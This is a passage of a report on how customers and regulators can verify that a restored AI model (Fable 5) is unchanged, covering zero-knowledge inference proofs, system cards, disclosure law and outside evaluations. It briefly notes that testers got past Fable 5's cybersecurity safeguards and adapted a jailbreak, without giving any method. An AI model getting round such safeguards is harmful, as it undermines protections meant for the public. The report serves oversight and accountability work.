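A zero-knowledge proof would let customers check an answer without trusting anyone who has seen the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once, then sends a proof with each answer. Anyone with the commitment, request, answer and proof can check that the committed model produced the answer, and learns nothing else about the weights.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how it can be done. Suppose that someone claims *AB* = *C* for three matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. Multiplying *A* by *B* in the ordinary way takes about 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random vector *r* and test whether

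$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup>. If the arithmetic is on whole numbers modulo a prime *p* and *C* is wrong anywhere, the test passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. With a 31-bit prime, that is about one in two billion.

Proof systems extend this idea to the whole calculation. The prover writes the calculation as a set of equations and commits to every number in it. The software then derives random challenges from those commitments and uses them to combine the equations into a few small checks. The prover has to fix its numbers before it learns the challenges, so it can't tailor a false calculation to them. For steps that are not simple multiplication, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. Some systems also mix in random values that hide the weights from the verifier.

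These proofs were very slow until recently. zkLLM (2024) took about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a faster system for much smaller models. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, but its measurements only cover layers up to 768 numbers wide, while modern models use 4,096 or more. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs at thousands of times that of plain inference.

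On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token. The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a system that proves longer texts on a single GPU but does not hide the weights. Attestable, a start-up, has also announced fast proofs, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the company has not published its code.

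| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable (August 2026) | A different model | 53 to 77 tokens per second |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |

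The rows are only roughly comparable because the models, hardware and lengths differ. Still, on the same model, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf, according to Anthropic's figures for both.

A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on a 24-thread CPU. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used serving program, needs to process the same text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Proving runs at 110 tokens per second, so one request occupies a GPU for a little over nine seconds. A provider with a million such requests a day would need about 108 H100s running constantly to prove them all, or about one to prove a random 1%.

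The commitment takes 39 minutes to produce and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make another. At a million requests a day, it lasts 16 days, which is shorter than the gap between Fable 5's suspension and its return. The provider also has to prove that each new commitment contains the same weights as the last. Otherwise, the proofs don't show that the model stayed the same from one commitment to the next, even without a pause. Solberg's commitment has no such limit. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights, so for now it suits open models.

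### The provable model is a slightly different model

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations on integers, but providers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic. A provider therefore has to convert its model into an integer version, which changes some answers. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. The conversion lowered the model's score from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU and from 88.6% to 88.0% on a set of school mathematics problems.

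FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the 16-bit original less often, at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text, but an entire answer still rarely matches. If disagreements were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match throughout. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored answers from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider that served those answers from its usual model would have failed to prove any of them exactly.

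The provider can solve this by serving the integer version to customers. Solberg wrote software that does so. It was slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version when serving one user at a time, but ran at 79% of the standard speed with 32 users. Switching to the integer version during a pause would itself change the output distribution, so the provider would have to switch at launch.

FlashProve also has an optional policy that accepts tokens other than the model's first choice, within limits the user can inspect. This makes ordinary answers easier to prove, but the proof no longer establishes how the provider generated the text. By default, a proof covers only one token. According to Ticong, checking every token of an answer made no measurable difference to speed. Solberg adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that an answer cut short still passes verification as a shorter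 answer. Sable covers both sampling and where the answer stops.

Another approach checks only random parts of the ordinary floating-point calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those along randomly chosen paths through the network. On Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run. But the check reveals some of the weights and internal values to the customer, and it can easily miss a small deviation outside the chosen paths.

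Song combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider serves its model as usual, records the calculation, and later proves that randomly selected blocks are correct to within rounding error. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, each random check misses the fault with a probability of at most ½. Song allows for a provider that retries 2<sup>64</sup> times and wants the total chance of successful cheating to stay below about 2<sup>−40</sup>. The number of checks *k* must therefore satisfy

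$$2^{64}\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^k \le 2^{-40}$$

which takes 104 checks. Song uses 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in total.

The drawback is that a provider could get just under half the calculation wrong on every answer and still pass. Lowering the tolerated share to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic ways to save money, such as routing a request to a cheaper model, make nearly the whole calculation wrong. That seems fair for model substitution, and a retrained snapshot would presumably fail too, since fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout the model. Song's main measurements use much smaller models than FlashProve's. A proof on a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song also lists as unfinished the argument that the fastest version hides everything it should.

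### What each method leaves out

Each method gives evidence only about what it measures or recomputes. The table shows what this means for the main parts of the served configuration.

| Part | Weight hash | Attestation | Rerunning with Token-DiFR | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixes the file, not its use | If the machine measures them | For sampled requests | For each proved token |
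| System prompt | No | If the machine measures it | If the checker receives it | If the provider commits to it |
| Reasoning budget | No | If the machine measures it | If the agreed settings include it | If the provider commits to it |
| Safety classifiers | No | If they run on measured machines | If the checker reruns them too | With their own commitment and proof |
| Router | No | If it runs on measured machines | For sampled requests | A request sent to the wrong model gets no valid proof |

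If Fable 5's hidden launch safeguard worked through prompt modification or steering vectors, a hash of the weights would still match, and so would an attestation that measured only the weights. A proof of the ordinary calculation would fail if the provider had added a steering vector, but it would still pass if the provider had altered a hidden prompt, unless the provider's commitment covered the prompt. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses this safeguard to argue that AI companies should take guarantees about inference as seriously as their published rules for model behavior.

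Song's system commits to hidden prompts, number formats and the sampling rule. It leaves out external classifiers and summaries of the model's reasoning because other models produce them, although a provider could commit to those models separately. A commitment to a hidden prompt shows that the prompt is the same as before but does not reveal what it contains.

### From a commitment to one user's request

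Suppose that Anthropic had set up a full chain of evidence for Fable 5 at launch. It could have worked like this:

1. On 9 June, Anthropic publishes eight salted hashes in a public log. They cover the weights, the inference software and number formats, the system prompt, the sampling rule, the reasoning settings, the safety classifiers, the routing rule and the fallback model. The one for the weights has the form that the proof system needs.
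2. An outside evaluator tests the model and records the eight hashes next to the scores.
3. On 1 July, Anthropic publishes the list again, with the same salts for everything it hasn't changed. Seven hashes match and the one for the classifiers is new.
4. On 2 July, a user asks Fable 5 to find the bug in a function and includes a random number. The software combines this with a secret number that Anthropic committed to earlier, so neither side can choose the seed.
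5. The new classifier allows the request, and Fable 5 answers.
6. Anthropic sends the answer with a proof that the committed classifier allowed this request and that the committed weights, prompt and settings produced this answer from this seed.
7. The user's software looks up both lists in the log, confirms that the hash for the weights is the same in each, and checks the proof.

The user now has strong evidence that June's weights produced this answer, under June's system prompt and July's classifier. If the classifier had blocked the request, the proof would instead show that the fallback model had answered. The user doesn't have to trust Anthropic for this evidence, but it does depend on the log's dates and on the user having the right list. Ticong makes a related point about FlashProve, whose users need to get the model's identifier from a trusted party other than the service they are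 checking.

The third step takes little work and would have settled some of the confusion in July. Anyone could have seen that Anthropic claimed to have changed only the classifiers, and an inspector could later have checked that claim. The last two steps connect the claim to the answer a customer receives. Based on FlashProve's figures, they would take about nine seconds of GPU time for a request of 1,024 tokens, plus the time needed to prove the classifier.

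The user has to treat a missing proof as a failed check. Otherwise, a provider could send proofs only when it had used the right model. But honest providers sometimes fail the check too, and Song shows that if these failures depend on the model's hidden calculations, they gradually leak information about the model. Song therefore aims to keep the failure rate for honest providers to at most about one in a million.

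No existing system covers this whole chain for a frontier model. FlashProve handles a large model but only 1,024 tokens of text, far less than many coding requests. According to Infobae, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model must be a mixture of experts, that the proof reveals its architecture, and that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. The protocol's soundness proofs are machine-checked, but they don't automatically apply to the fast program that customers would run.

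The chain can also include a capability result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes how a provider can prove the score its committed weights achieved on a test. Users can later challenge the provider to prove that an answer came from the same weights. The demonstrations used only small models, but an evaluator could get much of the benefit today by recording the hash next to the score, as in the second step.

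### What providers offer now

No frontier provider appears to publish evidence of this kind for its leading models. Anthropic has come closest in research, with FlashProve and the earlier *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which is about protecting model weights and users' data with trusted hardware. But Anthropic has announced no integration of FlashProve into Claude, and FlashProve's repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says there are no current plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

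Providers have their own reasons to want such evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* highlights proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, partly because it would help a company detect tampering by its own staff. Apple already runs an attested service at scale, and smaller companies sell attested access to open models. A provider could publish a dated hash with its next release, since this needs no special chips or new mathematics.

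## Disclosure, legal duties and outside inspection

Without technical proof, outsiders must rely mostly on what a provider writes about its model. The main document is the system card, a report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and is by far the most detailed public record of what Fable 5 could do in June 2026, but it is a poor baseline for judging whether the model was the same in July.

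### What a system card records

Anthropic says in the card that its evaluations used the final snapshots of the two models unless otherwise specified. The exceptions include some of the most important evidence on dangerous abilities. Experts who tested how far Mythos 5 could help with biological and chemical weapons used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse. Anthropic did not directly compare this version with the final one, but expects the two to have had broadly similar abilities in this area. That is probably right, but it is the same sort of assumption that customers had to make about Fable 5 on 1 July.

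Test results for safeguards go out of date faster than those for the weights. Anthropic tested how Fable 5 handled harmful requests with classifiers on and a near-final version of its app's system prompt. It calls these results "a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026", because it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. In another test, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8. After Anthropic installed a new cybersecurity classifier on 1 July, the 5% figure no longer applied to the service, even if the weights were identical.

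Many of the scores are also too imprecise to show a small change. Anthropic combines its benchmark results into a single index. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on it, with a 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4, and the best snapshot of the older Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with an interval of 156.2 to 162.8. Since the index barely separates these two models, it would be of little use for detecting a lightly retrained snapshot. Anthropic also recalculates every model's value when it adds new models, so the same model can have slightly different values in two cards.

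The card contains a good example of how misleading it can be to compare an old published score with a new one. In one of Anthropic's tests, the task is to make a small language model train faster. The result depends on the processor, and in earlier runs the test could land on any of several types. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed the processor and tested ten models again, with roughly 30 trials each. These are five of the results:

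| Model | Original speed-up | Speed-up in June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | +43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | +46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | +59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | +2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | −0.5% |

Someone who knew only the two scores for Opus 4.7 might well have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had improved the model. The mistake would have been worse for Sonnet 4.6, because its card mistakenly lists 16.53×. Anthropic noticed the problem only because it went back to the test.

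The exercise also shows that Anthropic can rerun old models under fixed conditions, and it could have done this with the June and July versions of Fable 5.

### What the change logs leave out

The version of the Fable 5 card online on 22 July lists changes made on 11 and 25 June, but none for the return on 1 July. Most entries correct the document. For example, the card had described a change to one benchmark's grading that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the published tests. On 25 June, Anthropic also changed its summary of alignment risk, the risk from the model pursuing harmful aims of its own, from "low" to "very low". This was a correction rather than a new assessment, because the body of an earlier copy already called the risk "very low" (Anthropic, 2026).

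One entry in the card's log does concern the service. On 11 June, Anthropic recorded that it had replaced the hidden safeguard on frontier-model development with a visible one. The log has no entry for the classifier Anthropic introduced on 1 July, although that classifier affected far more users. This omission is not evidence that the weights changed, but it means the log is not a complete history of the model. Anthropic announced the July classifier in its redeployment post and the August change to the biology safeguards in another post, so a customer has to put the history together from the log, both posts and the API documentation.

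The log also doesn't preserve the text it replaced, so readers must rely on copies like Willison's for the original passage on the hidden safeguard. Some services copy company documents more systematically. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) records 251 modified sentences between copies captured on 8 and 14 July, and gives a hash of each copy. Almost all the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page layout. The substantive one was a change log with a 10 July entry about a web-research test called BrowseComp and instructions for reproducing the result through Anthropic's public API.

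Outsiders can prove that the Sonnet 5 card changed and see exactly how, but they cannot do this for the model itself. The BrowseComp instructions also help with checking continuity, because with complete instructions a customer can run a published test on the endpoint before and after a pause without guessing at the settings.

### The two cards for GPT-5.6

OpenAI published two system cards within two weeks for GPT-5.6, a family of models made up of Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, explains that the US government had asked the company to start with a limited preview. OpenAI gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It promised an updated card for the general release and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July.

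The preview partners had a continuity question of their own, since the model they had tested in June might not have been the one on general sale in July. The introductions to the two cards don't settle it. The main changes between them are:

- OpenAI dropped the explanation of the limited preview.
- It added a point about stricter safeguards. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models.
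- It acknowledged that this creates friction for harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex.
- It described its safety testing as continuing during deployment, where the June card had said during the preview.

The tenfold figure compares Sol with earlier models, so it doesn't show whether, or by how much, OpenAI tightened the safeguards after 26 June. A preview partner would have needed a figure comparing June's Sol with July's.

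Many of the scores are identical in both cards. In each, Sol scores 60.5 on a test of medical answers for clinicians, with an average answer length of 3,228 characters, and 0.910 on one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in search results and tool output. A fresh run would almost certainly have changed the average length, so OpenAI presumably reused the June results. The July card also includes a note about some charts that OpenAI updated on 27 June. Reusing results is sensible if the snapshot is the same, but the reused results aren't evidence that it is. OpenAI also runs several of its safety tests without the production safeguards, so those scores would not change if it made the safeguards stricter.

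Both cards warn that the comparison values for older models come from "recent snapshots" and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The GPT-5.5 column may therefore describe a later version of the model than GPT-5.5's own card does. A reader cannot tell whether a difference comes from the snapshot or the test, because OpenAI also changes its graders and datasets over time. The scoring rule alone can change a score substantially. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right.

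OpenAI's method of forecasting how a new model will behave could be adapted into a good continuity test. The company took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model, Sol, write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the answers that broke its rules. To check the method, it also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own answers. The rate of rule-breaking in the rewritten answers typically differed from the rate in the originals by a factor of 1.2. After a pause, a provider could have the restored model rewrite answers from before the pause and compare the rates. By OpenAI's figures, a rise from 0.05% to 0.06% would be weak evidence that the model had changed, but a rise to 0.2% would need an explanation.

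### When the law requires a new report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the US law most directly relevant to Fable 5's return. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information satisfies the requirement.

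The law does not define "substantially modified" but leaves large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a related test. According to Anthropic's summary in the card, the company must publish a risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models it has already analysed. A model that came back unchanged or less capable would not meet that test.

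If Fable 5's weights were the same on 1 July, its return probably didn't require a new report in California, because the model was neither new nor modified. It is less clear whether the new classifier required one. The classifier is a separate program, so on the most natural reading Anthropic modified the service, not the model. But the report has to cover the assessment of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 depends heavily on its classifiers. A regulator could reasonably argue that removing them would amount to releasing a substantially modified model, though it would be harder to argue this about making them stricter.

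The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It means a change that the provider had not planned for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers of general-purpose models like Fable 5 have different duties. They must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, so the public may never see the updates. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that its own provider trains further normally counts as a later stage of the same model. Fable 5 could therefore have returned with different weights and still counted as the same model under EU law.

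The EU's Code of Practice for these models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, is more specific. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must update the report if they have grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The Code gives the example of further training that materially changes the model's abilities. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must normally also send an update at least every six months.

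These rules would probably apply as follows to the kinds of change a pause can involve. No court or regulator appears to have tested these readings.

| Change | New report under SB 53? | Updated report under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, service resumes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Stricter classifier | Probably not | Probably not, since the risk should fall |
| Looser classifier | Unclear | If it materially weakens the case that the risk is acceptable |
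| Retrained weights | If the developer's own criteria, or a regulator, count the change as substantial | If abilities or behaviour change enough to weaken that case |

By this reasoning, the law was more relevant to the August change than to the July return. In August, Anthropic loosened its biology classifier, and biology was where it had been least certain that Mythos 5 fell below its most serious threshold. The change may have been well within what its risk assessment allowed. But these laws concern danger, and a provider can make a model much less useful without making it more dangerous. The laws therefore offer almost no help to a customer who suspects that a restored model has become worse at debugging.

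New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to Fable 5's return. Its final version follows California's law closely, and the same argument over what counts as a substantial modification is likely to arise there. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which are a stronger check than reports because someone other than the developer examines the evidence. An audit would settle a continuity claim only if the auditor compared the model on the servers with the one in the report. An auditor examining a company's safety procedures has no particular reason to make that comparison.

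SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A provider that falsely claimed a restored model had no new hacking ability might well violate the law, but a provider that said nothing about the weights probably would not.

### What outside inspectors see

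Outside evaluators tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but often not in the form that customers received:

| Evaluator | What it tested | Version |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos 5's hacking ability | Early checkpoints |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Final launch version |
| METR | Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks | A snapshot from before the release, through an API |
| Gray Swan's public contest | Safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Opus 4.8, used in place of Fable 5 |
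| SecureBio, a non-profit | GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge of biology | Two checkpoints from before the release and one "railfree" version |

If their results are to influence the release, evaluators have to start testing before the final snapshot exists. They also need versions without safeguards to measure what the weights can do. But someone then has to establish that the results also hold for the released model. In the findings that Anthropic prints in its card, neither UK AISI nor METR reports comparing the snapshot it tested with the one Anthropic later served.

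METR had particularly limited access: an API, background information and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. An API is also the least useful kind of access for checking whether a model is unchanged, because an evaluator sees only what a customer sees, perhaps with fewer refusals.

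Tests of safeguards go out of date especially quickly. UK AISI found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for single questions within a few hours. With about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. Trajectory Labs, another tester, needed five days to adapt a jailbreak from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. Since revisions can disrupt existing attacks in this way, it isn't safe to assume that findings from June still held after the July revision. CAISI's test was valuable because it covered both the old and new safeguards.

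When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the US government more access. It will give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and its staff will work alongside the agencies. After a serious jailbreak, it will share its new safeguards so that the agencies can test them. Both commitments are substantial, and the second would cover a repeat of the June events, but neither includes letting the government confirm that the model it tested is the one customers are using.

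Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could make that check more easily. Leading developers pledged in September 2026 to accept them. An evaluator could record a hash of the tested snapshot, follow the file through its conversion for each type of chip, and compare the result with what a random selection of servers had loaded. This would require access to the serving systems, which is different from access to research staff or unreleased models. A pledge to admit evaluators therefore doesn't help show that a model is unchanged unless their mandate covers those systems and lets them publish what they find.

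The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself in certain circumstances, and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could presumably use this power to ask for a comparison of two snapshots, but the Act does not require it to make one after a pause.

### Why providers say so little

Providers have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a served configuration private. Someone who knows exactly what triggers a classifier can write requests that avoid it. Details of the inference software or the reasoning budget may help a competitor. Anthropic writes in the Fable 5 card that it is difficult to be fully transparent about how much AI speeds up its research "for competitive reasons". The Fable 5.1 card links to a redacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade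 secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

None of this explains why a provider would decline to say whether the weights are the same. A yes or no would help neither an attacker nor a competitor, and a salted hash wouldn't reveal the weights. The security argument is stronger for details of classifiers, but Anthropic had published the share of sessions that its safeguards affected at launch, so it evidently didn't think that kind of figure was too dangerous to release.

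Speed is a better excuse, because every day of the suspension cost Anthropic revenue and left customers without the model, and a full set of evaluations takes weeks. Anthropic had already made a similar trade-off at launch, when it prioritized strong, broad classifiers over precise ones to release Fable 5 sooner. But a continuity check based on hashes and a few thousand short questions takes much less work than a system card. The provider could also restore the service first and publish the scores a week later.

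A provider may also worry that a precise claim will turn out to be wrong. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip and several clouds, and its engineers have sometimes needed weeks to find out what had changed. It is fairly safe to say that the weights are the same, but a claim that nothing else has changed could be false without anyone at the company knowing. This is a reason to make separate claims about each part of the configuration, which are easier to get right than a general assurance and tell customers more.

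### What a continuity statement should contain

A useful statement would list each part of the served configuration as unchanged, changed, or not disclosed, with a reason. Listing a part as not disclosed is much better than leaving it out, because readers then know what information is missing. The table applies this approach to Fable 5's return.

| Field | What the provider would state | What Anthropic had published by 1 July 2026 |
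|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model name, endpoints, clouds, and the times at which service stopped and resumed | Dates for its own apps and API, with other clouds to follow |
| Weights | Same snapshot or not, with a hash first published before the pause | No direct statement |
| Inference | Changes to numerical precision, software and types of chip | Nothing specific |
| Settings | Changes to the system prompt, sampling and default reasoning budget | Nothing specific |
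| Safeguards | What changed, and the share of the same sample of requests flagged before and after | A new classifier that flags more harmless requests, with no rate |
| Fallback | Which model answers blocked requests, and where this happens automatically | Opus 4.8 |
| Capability | Old and new scores on the same items, with the harness, the margin and results with classifiers on and off | No comparison |
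| Outside checks | Who tested which version, with what access, and what they did not check | CAISI's test of the old and new safeguards |
| Later changes | Where the provider will record them, with earlier versions kept available | Posts and documentation in several places |

The provider can complete the entries for weights and capability only if it published the hash and saved the test results before it knew there would be a pause. It could fill in all the others on the day the service resumes. If it had to restore the service before finishing the tests, it could write "not yet tested" and give a date for the results.
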